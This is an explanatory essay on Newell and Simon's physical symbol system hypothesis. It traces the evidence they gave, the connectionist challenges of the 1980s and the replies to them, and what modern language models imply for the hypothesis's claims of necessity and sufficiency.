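# Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis and how it has held up

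## What Newell and Simon claimed and the evidence they gave

The physical symbol system hypothesis, which was central to early artificial intelligence and cognitive science, holds that a machine able to store and manipulate symbols has all the means that general intelligence requires, and that nothing without those means can be generally intelligent. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the hypothesis its standard wording in their Turing Award lecture in Minneapolis on 20 October 1975, which was published in March 1976.

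Both men were then at Carnegie-Mellon University and had worked together for about twenty years, at first with the programmer J. C. Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Simon had come to computing from the study of organisations. He later won the Nobel Prize in economics. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the prize mainly honoured his work on bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power. That idea matters here because half of the lecture is about how a system with limited resources can find an answer.

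### What a physical symbol system is

In their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon describe a symbol as a physical pattern. Symbols occur as components of larger structures, which Newell and Simon call expressions. Within an expression, symbols are physically related, for instance by being next to one another. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them, so the collection changes over time. The machine exists in a world that contains other things besides its expressions.

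A delivery robot's memory, for example, might hold the expression (IN PARCEL ROOM-4), made of three symbols. When someone moves the parcel, a process replaces ROOM-4 with ROOM-7. So far the process only manipulates marks, and two further notions are needed to connect those marks to anything.

The first is designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The robot's expression designates the parcel's location because the robot, given the expression, drives to the right room. The second is interpretation. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process. The robot can interpret (FETCH PARCEL) if it can take the expression from memory as an instruction and carry it out.

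The lecture then adds five conditions, with almost no discussion, though its authors call all of them important:

1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever. Nothing about the pattern PARCEL fixes in advance what it stands for.
2. For every process the machine can perform, there is an expression that designates it.
3. The machine can build any expression at all, and it can alter an existing one in whatever way a task requires.
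4. Expressions are stable: they stay as they are until some process changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

These conditions exclude many systems, including thermostats. A thermostat's state depends on the room's temperature, so it has something like designation, but it cannot build new expressions or hold a description of its own workings. As Newell and Simon say, an ordinary computer with enough memory meets the conditions. Their system strongly resembles every general-purpose computer, and most of all a machine defined by LISP, the list-handling programming language that John McCarthy created in 1959–60.

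Formal logic treated symbols as meaningless tokens to be manipulated by rules. Turing's abstract machines of the 1930s mechanised this manipulation, and the stored-program computers of the 1940s let a machine treat its own programs as data. According to the lecture, symbols first designated something in 1956, with list processing. A memory cell could now hold the address of another list, so having the symbol gave the machine access to what it stood for. Colleagues kept asking the inventors where the actual data were, and found it odd that there were only symbols pointing to other symbol structures.

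In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell refined the definition in two ways that matter later. He made designation relative to a process. In the version Augusto quotes in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (2021), X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behavior depends on Y when P takes X as input. Y can also be out of reach when P runs. The robot's camera sees the parcel at ten o'clock and the machine writes an expression; at noon the steering routine reads the expression and acts on where the parcel was. A routine that only prints the expression depends on its spelling and not on the parcel, so the expression does not designate the parcel relative to that routine.

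Newell also cautioned that this notion of a symbol is internal to the theory, and that it is a further hypothesis that the notion covers everyday symbols such as words and numerals.

The word "symbol" remains somewhat ambiguous, and much of the later argument depends on how it is read. The narrow reading covers only discrete, recombinable tokens like those of a LISP program, while the broad reading covers any internal pattern that stands for something. The first clause of the definition, about physical patterns, fits the broad reading, but the five conditions favour the narrow one. A pattern fails the third or the fourth condition if the system cannot put it into new expressions at will, or if it fades and blurs without any process having changed it.

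### The hypothesis

Newell and Simon claim: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They explain each term in this claim.

"Necessary" means that any system that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organized to show general intelligence. This does not imply that a payroll computer is intelligent, only that a big enough machine of this kind would be if it were organized in the right way. Newell and Simon use "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope of intelligence seen in people. In any real situation, the system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition concerns only behaviour and does not require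 consciousness.

Newell and Simon accept that their hypothesis implies intelligence will be realized by a universal computer. Such a machine can carry out any computation that someone can specify, so it can reproduce a brain's workings if they amount to a computation. But Newell and Simon insist that their hypothesis goes much further, because it specifies an architecture.

A computer that simulated a brain molecule by molecule would illustrate the gap. The simulation might behave intelligently, and the computer would be manipulating symbols, but those symbols would designate molecules. This would not show whether the brain contains symbols for parcels and rooms. The necessity claim is that a proper analysis of the brain itself would find expressions in it, along with processes that build and change them.

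Newell's 1980 paper works through a small example of a symbol system and, as UCSD's *Reading guide* explains, shows that it is computationally equivalent to a universal machine. Augusto reports the stronger statement that symbol systems are the same as universal machines. If so, anyone who believes that a computer could simulate a brain accurately enough already accepts the sufficiency claim, whatever they think about symbols. The sufficiency claim has content of its own only if it is about machines whose symbols designate things in the task at hand, and Newell and Simon tested it as a claim about such machines.

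### How symbols are supposed to solve problems

In the lecture, Newell and Simon also proposed the heuristic search hypothesis to explain how a physical symbol system uses its means for intelligence. According to this hypothesis, the system represents solutions to problems as symbol structures, and it solves a problem by generating structures and progressively modifying them until it produces a solution.

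For Newell and Simon, a problem consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. They also use this account to answer the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Their answer is that a person can have the test for a solution before having the solution.

The lecture's worked example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. With numbers, it might be 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. The test accepts any expression X = E for which 5E + 3 equals 2E + 12. A crude generator could propose 0, 1, 2 and so on for E. It would succeed here on the fourth try, but it would never stop if the answer were a fraction. A better generator compares the current expression with the target form, X = some number, and removes one difference at a time.

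| Current expression | Difference from the form "X = number" | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| 5X + 3 = 2X + 12 | an X-term on the right | subtract 2X from both sides |
| 3X + 3 = 12 | a 3 added on the left | subtract 3 from both sides |
| 3X = 9 | X has a coefficient of 3 | divide both sides by 3 |
| X = 3 | none | apply the test: both sides of the original come to 18 |

Each line is an expression that the generator produces from the previous one. Two kinds of information guide the process. The first, which is the same for every problem of this class, is that the generator makes only changes that leave the equation's solution unchanged. The second is the difference that still remains, which is new at each step. Newell and Simon use the term "means-ends analysis" for choosing an action because it reduces a detected difference.

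The algebra problem is unusually easy because there is only one sensible move at each point, whereas most problems offer several. If every expression leads to B others, a search D steps deep has B to the power D branches, so ten options at each of six steps make a million. Chess programs of the time searched trees of about that size, while grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Newell and Simon conclude that intelligence consists in using information about the problem to avoid most of the search, so the amount of search does not measure it. They also doubted that brute force would ever be a promising route to good chess.

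Newell and Simon also saw that a player might hardly search at all. Research on chess masters suggested that much of their skill lies in recognizing familiar patterns on the board, on the order of 50,000, each linked to a suitable action. They treated this recognition as another way of using information, but acknowledged that experience with such symbol systems was still extremely limited.

### Working programs

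Newell and Simon say they know of no way to derive the link between symbols and intelligence by logic alone, so it has to rest on empirical evidence, of which they offer three kinds.

The evidence for sufficiency came from picking tasks that seem to call for intelligence and writing programs that can do them. The first success was Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and Shaw devised in 1955–56 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It often worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A, which was hopefully easier. Newell and Simon took the program to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually regarded as the start of the field, although *Executable Archaeology* (2026) notes that it was not yet fully running on any machine. The program later proved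 38 of the first 52 theorems in the treatise's second chapter.

That result can now be roughly checked. In *Executable Archaeology*, a separate paper with the same main title, Shrager (2026) transcribed the code of a 1963 teaching version, wrote an interpreter for its obsolete programming language, and ran it. The program proved 16 of the 23 elementary logic theorems it attempted, which Shrager considers consistent with the original's behavior within its search limits.

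The General Problem Solver followed in about 1957. Its makers wanted to separate the methods of problem solving from knowledge of any one subject. The program had three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. Any of these could lead to others. For example, if an object was in the wrong form for an operator, changing its form became the next goal. In one case that Augusto describes, the program derived "not (not-Q and P)" from "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", one rule of inference at a time.

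By 1975 there were scores of such programs, perhaps hundreds, and the list of tasks had grown to include language, visual scenes, speech and the writing of programs. Newell and Simon saw no sign yet of a limit to the approach, but they also reported that few programs solved problems at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. In chess, some kinds of theorem proving and many puzzles, programs had reached the level of competent amateurs. Programs that had to see, understand speech or move a robot were nowhere near human level. Newell and Simon attributed part of the human advantage in these tasks to the parallel structure of the eye and ear. This was a significant concession, because the rest of their lecture treats a symbol system as a device that does one thing at a time.

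This evidence supports the sufficiency claim only by extrapolation. No program in 1975 had anything like general intelligence, and writing many programs that each do one task does not show that a single program could do them all. Newell and Simon knew this, which is why they put so much weight on the General Problem Solver and on the search for mechanisms that many programs could share. Their extrapolation was reasonable in 1975, but unproven.

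### Models of human thinking, and the missing rival

Newell and Simon used evidence from psychology to support the claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. If people are intelligent because they are physical symbol systems, it should be possible to write symbol-manipulating programs that solve problems in the way people do. Researchers had subjects think aloud while working on a problem, recorded what they said, and compared the record with the steps a program took. They also used such records to design programs, and many of General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from studying them carefully. Newell and Simon could fairly report in their lecture that models of this type dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

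The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 textbook gave cognitive psychology its name, found computer programs useful as an analogy for mental processes. But, as Augusto recounts, he rejected the idea that they simulate human thought, and he criticised Logic Theorist in particular.

The think-aloud evidence is also biased toward thinking that people can put into words. People solve logic exercises and puzzles in steps they can report, but they can't describe how they recognize a face. A good match between program and record therefore shows that some human thinking, at some level of description, resembles symbol manipulation. This is far from enough to establish the necessity claim that all generally intelligent systems, including ones nobody has built yet, are symbol systems.

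The last kind of evidence is negative. Newell and Simon argue that no specific competing hypothesis existed. The candidates were behaviourism, which explained conduct by links between stimulus and response, and Gestalt psychology, which stressed the perception of wholes. Newell and Simon say that neither had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that neither was nearly as precise as a program. They considered both so vague that one could fairly easily restate them in information-processing terms and absorb them into the symbol system hypothesis.

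This seems a fair description of psychology in 1975. But it is the weakest of the three as evidence for necessity, because it holds only until someone proposes a specific rival, as neural-network researchers did in the 1980s. The remark about absorbing vague theories also weakens Newell and Simon's case. If almost any account of the mind can be redescribed as a symbol system, then "symbol" is being used in its broad sense, and finding symbols everywhere is not much of a discovery.

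### Can a necessary condition have exceptions?

Newell and Simon say that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence about the natural world can settle whether it is true. They call it a law of qualitative structure, a short and general statement that sets the terms on which a science works, and they compare it with the cell doctrine, plate tectonics, atomism and the germ theory of disease. They point out that germ theory has many exceptions, since plenty of diseases have other causes. It was still a great discovery, because doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for, even though they would not always find it.

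The comparison with germ theory suits a claim about what is usually the case, but not the necessity claim as Newell and Simon worded it. In their lecture, they state germ theory for "most diseases", whereas the necessity claim covers "any system" that shows general intelligence. The cell doctrine, also on their list, is a better parallel because they state it for all living organisms. A living thing not made of cells would be a serious problem for that doctrine, and one generally intelligent system that turned out on analysis not to be a physical symbol system would likewise make the necessity claim false. Its defenders could retreat to a weaker claim, such as that intelligent systems are mostly symbol systems or that symbols are the first thing to look for. Either might be true and useful without symbols being necessary.

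The sufficiency claim has the opposite difficulty. A single success would establish it. Repeated failures would make it less likely but couldn't refute it, because there might always be some way of organizing the machine that nobody has tried.

Newell's 1980 paper also lists thirteen constraints that a mind must satisfy, including operating in real time, coping with error and the unexpected, using language, learning from the environment and arising through evolution. According to Augusto, the hypothesis directly addresses only three of them: using symbols, being realizable in a brain and being realizable in a physical system.

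When a law has exceptions, the number of cases it explains also matters. Doctors could weigh the diseases that germ theory fails to explain against the many that it explains very well. In 1975 humans were the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and whether people are physical symbol systems was part of what Newell and Simon had to establish.

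## The connectionist challenge of the 1980s and the replies to it

Newell and Simon could say in 1975 that their hypothesis had no specific rival, but about ten years later connectionism had become one. Connectionism explains thinking by networks of simple units whose weighted connections change through learning. The approach spread so fast that Smolensky, himself a connectionist, wrote in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that recent meetings of the Cognitive Science Society resembled pep rallies.

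### How a network computes and learns

Each unit in a network has an activation, which is a number, and each connection between units has a weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection. Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4. The third unit receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (Most networks then put this sum through another function, such as a threshold.) If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.4. A common learning rule changes each weight by the product of the error, the sending unit's activation and a learning rate. With a rate of 0.5, the weights become 1.0 and −0.3, and the same input now gives 0.85. Many networks also have hidden units between input and output. The training examples don't specify what values these should take, so a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each one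 contributed to the error.

After thousands of such corrections, what the network has learned is stored in its weights, which do the job of a program in an ordinary computer. This is why networks seemed to lack symbols. An engineer can point to the expression (IN PARCEL ROOM-4) in the delivery robot's memory, and a process can copy it or change part of it. In a typical network, the same fact would be spread over many weights that also store other facts, and no process would pick it out and edit it.

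### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. The usual explanation was that the child has discovered a rule, "add -ed", and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered an alternative without any stored rule. Most readers first saw it in 1986 as a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that made connectionism famous.

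The model had one layer of units for the sound of a verb's stem, another for the sound of its past tense, and adjustable connections between them. Each unit stood for a fine detail of three neighbouring sounds; Smolensky gives the example of "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A word was a pattern across many of these units, so no single unit stood for "go" or "went".

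Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and ran 190 more passes through the whole set. Soon after the addition, the model began to regularize irregular verbs it had already learned, but it recovered with more training. On 86 verbs that were not in the training set, it got about 92% of the sound features right for the regular verbs and about 84% for the irregular ones.

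Those percentages overstate how many words the model got right, because a word is right only if all its features are. In their 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince pointed out that the model got the past tense wrong for about a third of the 72 new regular verbs. For "mail" it produced "membled". A child who knows the rule can apply it to any verb, however odd the verb sounds.

Pinker and Prince also had deeper objections. The model mapped sounds to sounds, so it could not give "ring" the past tense "rang" and "wring" the past tense "wrung", since the two stems sound the same. English speakers also say that a baseball player "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and the model did not represent nouns. It could also have learned patterns that no human language uses, such as reversing the order of a word's sounds. The model's dip in performance came just when its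 vocabulary jumped from ten verbs to 420, which added many regular ones. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in what children hear.

These objections are strong against this model but less so against networks in general, which could, for instance, include units for meaning or grammar. In a later public letter, Pinker and Prince stressed that they had never claimed networks of this kind could not learn the past tense in principle. They were asking how people actually learn it. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe the chapter as enormously successful at stimulating research, including research by people who thought it was wrong.

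A network that produces "comed" behaves as if it had a rule for adding "-ed", but it contains no expression designating that rule. The past tense matters to Newell and Simon's hypothesis mainly because it shows that behaviour can fit a rule even when the system doesn't store the rule as an expression. Much of the case for symbols in the human mind had depended on inferring stored rules from behaviour in roughly this way.

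### Smolensky: rules as approximations

Smolensky turned this into a general position. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules step by step, as a physics student does when applying an equation from a textbook. He called the part of the mind that does this the conscious rule interpreter, and thought that symbolic programs modelled it quite well. Newell and Simon's think-aloud experiments dealt largely with this kind of thinking. But he attributed perception, fluent speech and expert intuition to what he called the intuitive processor. He rejected traditional cognitive science's assumption that this processor also ran on rules, only unconscious ones, with symbols that meant roughly what words mean.

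In Paul Smolensky's account, a concept such as "coffee" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He called the activities of single units subsymbols. They interact by simple numerical equations, and exact laws hold only at this level. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are still useful, but they are incomplete, informal or only approximately true. He compared this to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe a falling stone very well, although the underlying process does not follow them exactly.

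A small network for reasoning about an electrical circuit illustrates the idea. It contains many soft numerical constraints, each of which favours some combinations of changes in voltage, current and resistance over others, but Ohm's law is not programmed into it as a rule. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it settles on the answers that the laws of circuits require. If it has too little time, or the question is inconsistent, its answers depart from the laws gradually, whereas a program that applied the laws as strict rules might fail.

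Smolensky argued that networks could be something new even though ordinary computers can simulate them. The symbols in such a simulation designate activations and weights, not coffee or voltage, much as the symbols in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a brain designate molecules. His hypothesis would be false, however, if a network did nothing except carry out a symbolic program exactly, because the program would then be a complete account of its thinking.

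He acknowledged that this research programme had little proof behind it so far. He wrote that networks faced serious obstacles to matching the power of symbolic computation, and that a substantial empirical test of the connectionist hunch was probably at least a decade away.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought they had identified one of those obstacles. Their 1988 article in *Cognition*, published in the same issue as Pinker and Prince's critique, starts from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

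If the mind is a symbol system, it is easy to explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The system represents the first thought as something like LOVES(JOHN, MARY), an expression that literally contains the symbols for John, Mary and loving. A system that can build this expression has everything it needs to build LOVES(MARY, JOHN). Similarly, a process that infers "P" from "P and Q" depends only on the form of the expression, so it works whatever P and Q are.

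Fodor and Pylyshyn also appealed to productivity. People can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, if one ignores limits of memory and lifespan, and a finite mind can do this only by combining a finite stock of parts. This argument is a bit weaker than the one from systematicity, which doesn't require ignoring those limits. Nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences, and a critic can deny that the idealization is fair.

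In a network, by contrast, unrelated patterns might represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the network could learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. Either their networks lack structured representations and fail to explain systematicity, or they have such representations, along with processes that respond to the structure, and merely implement a symbol system. In the second case, the networks belong to the study of how the brain's hardware runs the mind's program.

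The necessity claim would still hold in either case, because a network in the first case would not have general intelligence and a network in the second would itself be a physical symbol system.

It is easy to mistake this for a claim that networks can't behave systematically, but a network that implements a symbol system obviously can. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, bring out the difference with a tiny language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a plain list and behave perfectly. But if every mind of this kind turned out to have all four sentences, the list would not explain why none of them has only three. (They also report that one recent network fails even the behavioural test.)

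Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that a symbol system need not be systematic either. Its designer could add a restriction that only JOHN may fill the first place in LOVES, and the system could then never represent Mary as loving anyone. They answer that symbol systems are systematic by default, because such a restriction is an extra complication that needs a special reason. That seems right, but it weakens the argument from a claim that only symbols can explain systematicity to a claim that symbols explain it more simply, and how much more simply depends on what connectionists can build.

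Some connectionists were already trying to build structured representations into networks, and not all of them wanted to get rid of symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that connectionists do without such representations, despite numerous attempts to include them. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, thought that connectionists might have to reimplement the symbolic level, rather than reject it, to make further progress.

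### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky's own answer to the dilemma was to put structure into patterns of activity. He represents each participant (a "filler") by a list of numbers, and each part it can play (a "role") by another. For example, John could be (1,0) and Mary (0,1), with (1,0) also standing for the agent role, the one who loves, and (0,1) for the patient role, the one who is loved. For simplicity, this example omits the verb, which would need its own role.

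Adding the fillers alone gives (1,1) for both sentences, so the network would represent that John and Mary are involved but not who loves whom. Smolensky instead multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The product is a grid of every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. John as agent gives the rows (1,0) and (0,0), and Mary as patient gives the rows (0,0) and (0,1). The sum of the two grids represents "John loves Mary".

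| Sentence | Fillers simply added | Fillers multiplied by roles, then added | Result times the agent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1,1) | rows (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), which is John |
| Mary loves John | (1,1) | rows (0,1), (1,0) | (0,1), which is Mary |

The last column matters most. Multiplying the grid by the agent vector recovers the agent, and multiplying it by the patient vector recovers the patient. A network can do this with ordinary weighted sums, and the same operation works for any pair of fillers. So if a network built this way can represent one of the sentences, it can also represent the other.

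The scheme doesn't need a separate slot for each role. It looks like a symbol system with these numbers because the first column of the grid is a slot for the agent, but the roles can also be agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). "John loves Mary" then has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). All four units are active, and neither column belongs to the agent alone. Multiplying the grid by the new agent vector still gives (1, 0), or John.

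With two numbers per role, the method allows only two roles that don't overlap. If someone adds a recipient role (0.6, 0.8) to the original pair, a request for the agent returns John plus 0.6 of the recipient. Sentences inside sentences need further multiplication, so with 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, the network needs 1,000 units for one level of structure, 10,000 for two and 100,000 for three. This growth quickly limits productivity, although human understanding of nested sentences also reaches its limits quickly.

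Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that Smolensky's tensor products do not meet the challenge. In a classical expression, the symbol JOHN is physically present whenever the whole expression is, so it can cause things to happen. In the grid with spread-out roles, only the four activations are physically present, and an observer has to calculate "John as agent" from them. They also argued that nothing about networks requires tensor products, so Smolensky could build an unsystematic network just as well as a systematic one.

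The first objection seems to help Smolensky more than it hurts him. If the constituents aren't physically separate but the network still treats sentences systematically, then it is not a classical system in Fodor's sense, and it avoids the second horn of the dilemma. The other objection is harder to answer, though it resembles the one about restricted symbol systems. In both cases the explanation comes from a particular design rather than the general type of machine.

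A network that uses tensor products may or may not be a physical symbol system, depending on what it does with its grids. If it only stores them, extracts fillers exactly and builds new grids from those fillers, it creates and modifies expressions, and so seems to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon never required the parts of an expression to occupy separate places in memory, although they did describe the parts as physically related. If the network instead transforms whole grids in ways that no symbolic program describes exactly, it is the kind of system Smolensky wanted.

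### Are the patterns in a network symbols?

Newell and Simon both continued to defend symbols, in different ways. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell assigned networks and symbols to different time scales. Neural circuits take around ten milliseconds to act, while the simplest deliberate act takes around a hundred. Networks could describe the faster level, and symbols would appear in the slower processes built from it. He also argued that any large mind should need symbols because it can't keep all its knowledge where processing happens, so it needs local tokens that give access to knowledge stored elsewhere. This argument has less force against a small network, which stores its knowledge in the weights that do the processing.

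Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argued mainly against researchers who held that people usually act by responding directly to their situation, with little planning or internal representation. They replied that the systems these researchers had built were full of symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that can designate something, and they put no limit on what the pattern is made of, so the activation of a single neuron or a stretch of DNA can be one. Rodney Brooks had built simple mobile robots to show how far a machine could get without representation, but Vera and Simon called them very good examples of orthodox symbol systems.

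Much of the later argument concerned Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon, which Vera and Simon called a symbolic system. One version steered with a neural network called ALVINN, which learned by matching camera images to a human driver's steering. Vera and Simon wrote in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic, but did not argue the point there. They did note that the network could follow a road but could not choose a left turn to reach a destination. After a turn from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, the system also could not detect that it should switch to another network. A separate program with a map made such decisions. Navlab's engineers said that the networks needed a source of symbolic knowledge to plan a journey.

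Navlab combined a symbolic planner with a neural network, ALVINN, whose internal patterns stood for roads and whose outputs stood for steering directions. The whole system was therefore symbolic on the broad reading, but only the planner was on the narrow one.

Dean Pomerleau, who had created ALVINN, disagreed. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994), he and Touretzky complained that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis by forcing ALVINN into it. If every signal counts as a symbol, no experiment could count against either the sufficiency claim or the necessity claim. Sufficiency would then follow from the possibility of simulating a brain on a computer, and necessity from the fact that every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals.

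According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Symbols and Situations*, Philip Agre had made a similar complaint in 1993, that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". Wells also objected in 1996 that Vera and Simon had left out a defining property of a physical symbol system, the ability to carry out any computation. Brooks's robots lacked this ability, as do feed-forward networks such as ALVINN.

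In a 1994 reply, Vera and Simon stood by their position, arguing that a pattern is a symbol because it denotes something, whether it is in a LISP program or a network, and that ALVINN's patterns do denote. This position is consistent and has some support in Newell and Simon's description of symbols as physical patterns. But it concerns only symbols, while Touretzky and Pomerleau's objection is about symbol systems, which must also store and modify expressions. Vera and Simon's own 1993 restatement of the hypothesis still requires something close to this, since it describes a system that can build complex structures out of patterns, keep them in memory and change them. ALVINN turned each camera image into a steering direction and kept no such structures.

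Their view is probably most defensible if it holds that ALVINN contained symbols in the broad sense but was not a physical symbol system, while the whole van, with its map and plans, was one. This version would keep the hypothesis from being trivial, and a network that could both plan the journey and steer without building and changing expressions would refute the necessity claim.

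## What neural networks can now do without built-in symbols

In 2007, neural networks were still far from being able to plan a journey, and Nils Nilsson pointed to such limits in defending Newell and Simon. Nilsson was a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build Shakey, an early robot that planned its actions with logical formulas. In his paper that year, *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, he wrote that no non-symbolic process had yet produced systems able to "prove theorems, make and execute plans, and summarize newspaper stories". He thought that if one ever did, the best explanation of its behaviour would be that it used symbols. He also expected human-level systems to combine symbolic and non-symbolic parts.

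His remark about theorems, plans and newspaper stories was fair at the time, but language models have since overtaken it.

### What language models can do

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which the network's layers successively adjust based on the earlier text. The list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The network uses the final numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and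 to work through problems in writing.

Engineers never enter a grammar, a fact about parcels or a procedure for reducing differences. Keller and Eisenmann therefore call these models purely connectionist. They are right about what engineers build in, but the text already consists of discrete tokens that the network can recombine.

Such models now routinely summarize newspaper stories. They can also prove theorems. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with new problems every year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was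 not new mathematics, but the proof is far more complex than those Logic Theorist found for 38 theorems of elementary logic.

The best evidence on plans is probably the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can carry out paid freelance work from start to finish. It contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

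That still leaves most of the projects undone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. So these models may not yet have the full scope of human intelligence that Newell and Simon had in mind. But Newell and Simon had to extrapolate from scores of programs that each did one thing, whereas a single language model proves theorems, edits video and writes software.

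### The record of hand-built symbolic programs

Expert systems were the main attempt to turn symbolic AI into something useful. Their builders interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and had a general program chain the rules together. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacteria and choose antibiotics. In an evaluation published in 1979, expert judges accepted 65% of its recommendations for treating meningitis, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists.

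MYCIN's rules covered only bacterial infections, and larger systems were expensive to maintain. XCON, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep rewriting them as the company's products changed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge. After decades of work, Cyc contained millions of statements but was nowhere close to general intelligence.

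Symbol systems did better at chess, though not in the way Newell and Simon expected. In their 1975 lecture, they had judged brute force unpromising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining more than a hundred million positions a second. It also had thousands of features for judging a position, a book of openings and ways of looking further ahead along critical lines, but it won largely by search.

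None of this refutes the sufficiency claim, since some other way of organizing a symbol system might still work. XCON and Cyc show how hard it is to write down by hand what an intelligent system needs to know. A symbol system might instead learn most of its expressions, so the failure to reach general intelligence after decades of effort is evidence mainly against hand-coding.

Running language models on ordinary computers does little to support Newell and Simon's claim. As in any simulation of a neural network, the symbols in the software stand for weights and activations, not for things in the world such as parcels and rooms.

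### Symbols as a description of the problem

Language models do more to weaken the psychological evidence for the necessity claim. People combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. The argument was that only symbol systems can do such things, so people must be symbol systems. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reject the premise that only symbol systems can do these things, because neural networks now do them too.

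Language models can combine concepts that probably never appeared together in their training data, as when they write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training set. Random errors would also produce new structures, but these sentences were mostly grammatical. Models can also learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Until recently, only models with built-in symbols could reproduce the human ability to generalize from so few examples.

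Griffiths and colleagues use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between the problem a system solves and the procedure by which it solves it. A cash register and a child can both add 7 and 5. Arithmetic describes what they work out, but not how either does it. In the same way, logic and grammar may describe the problems human minds have to solve, while something more like a neural network finds approximate answers. This is close to Smolensky's view of rules as approximations, but Griffiths and colleagues have working systems, while Smolensky had little more than a hunch in 1988.

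They concede that these systems learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as sentences and computer programs. A defender of Newell and Simon could argue that networks behave intelligently only because symbol-using minds had already done the hard part and written down the results. Even if that is true, it does not save the necessity claim as worded, which is about what analysis will find in the intelligent system itself, not the source of its training data. Written language also does not establish that the people who wrote it have symbols in their heads. Newell himself treated the connection between internal symbols and everyday words as a further hypothesis.

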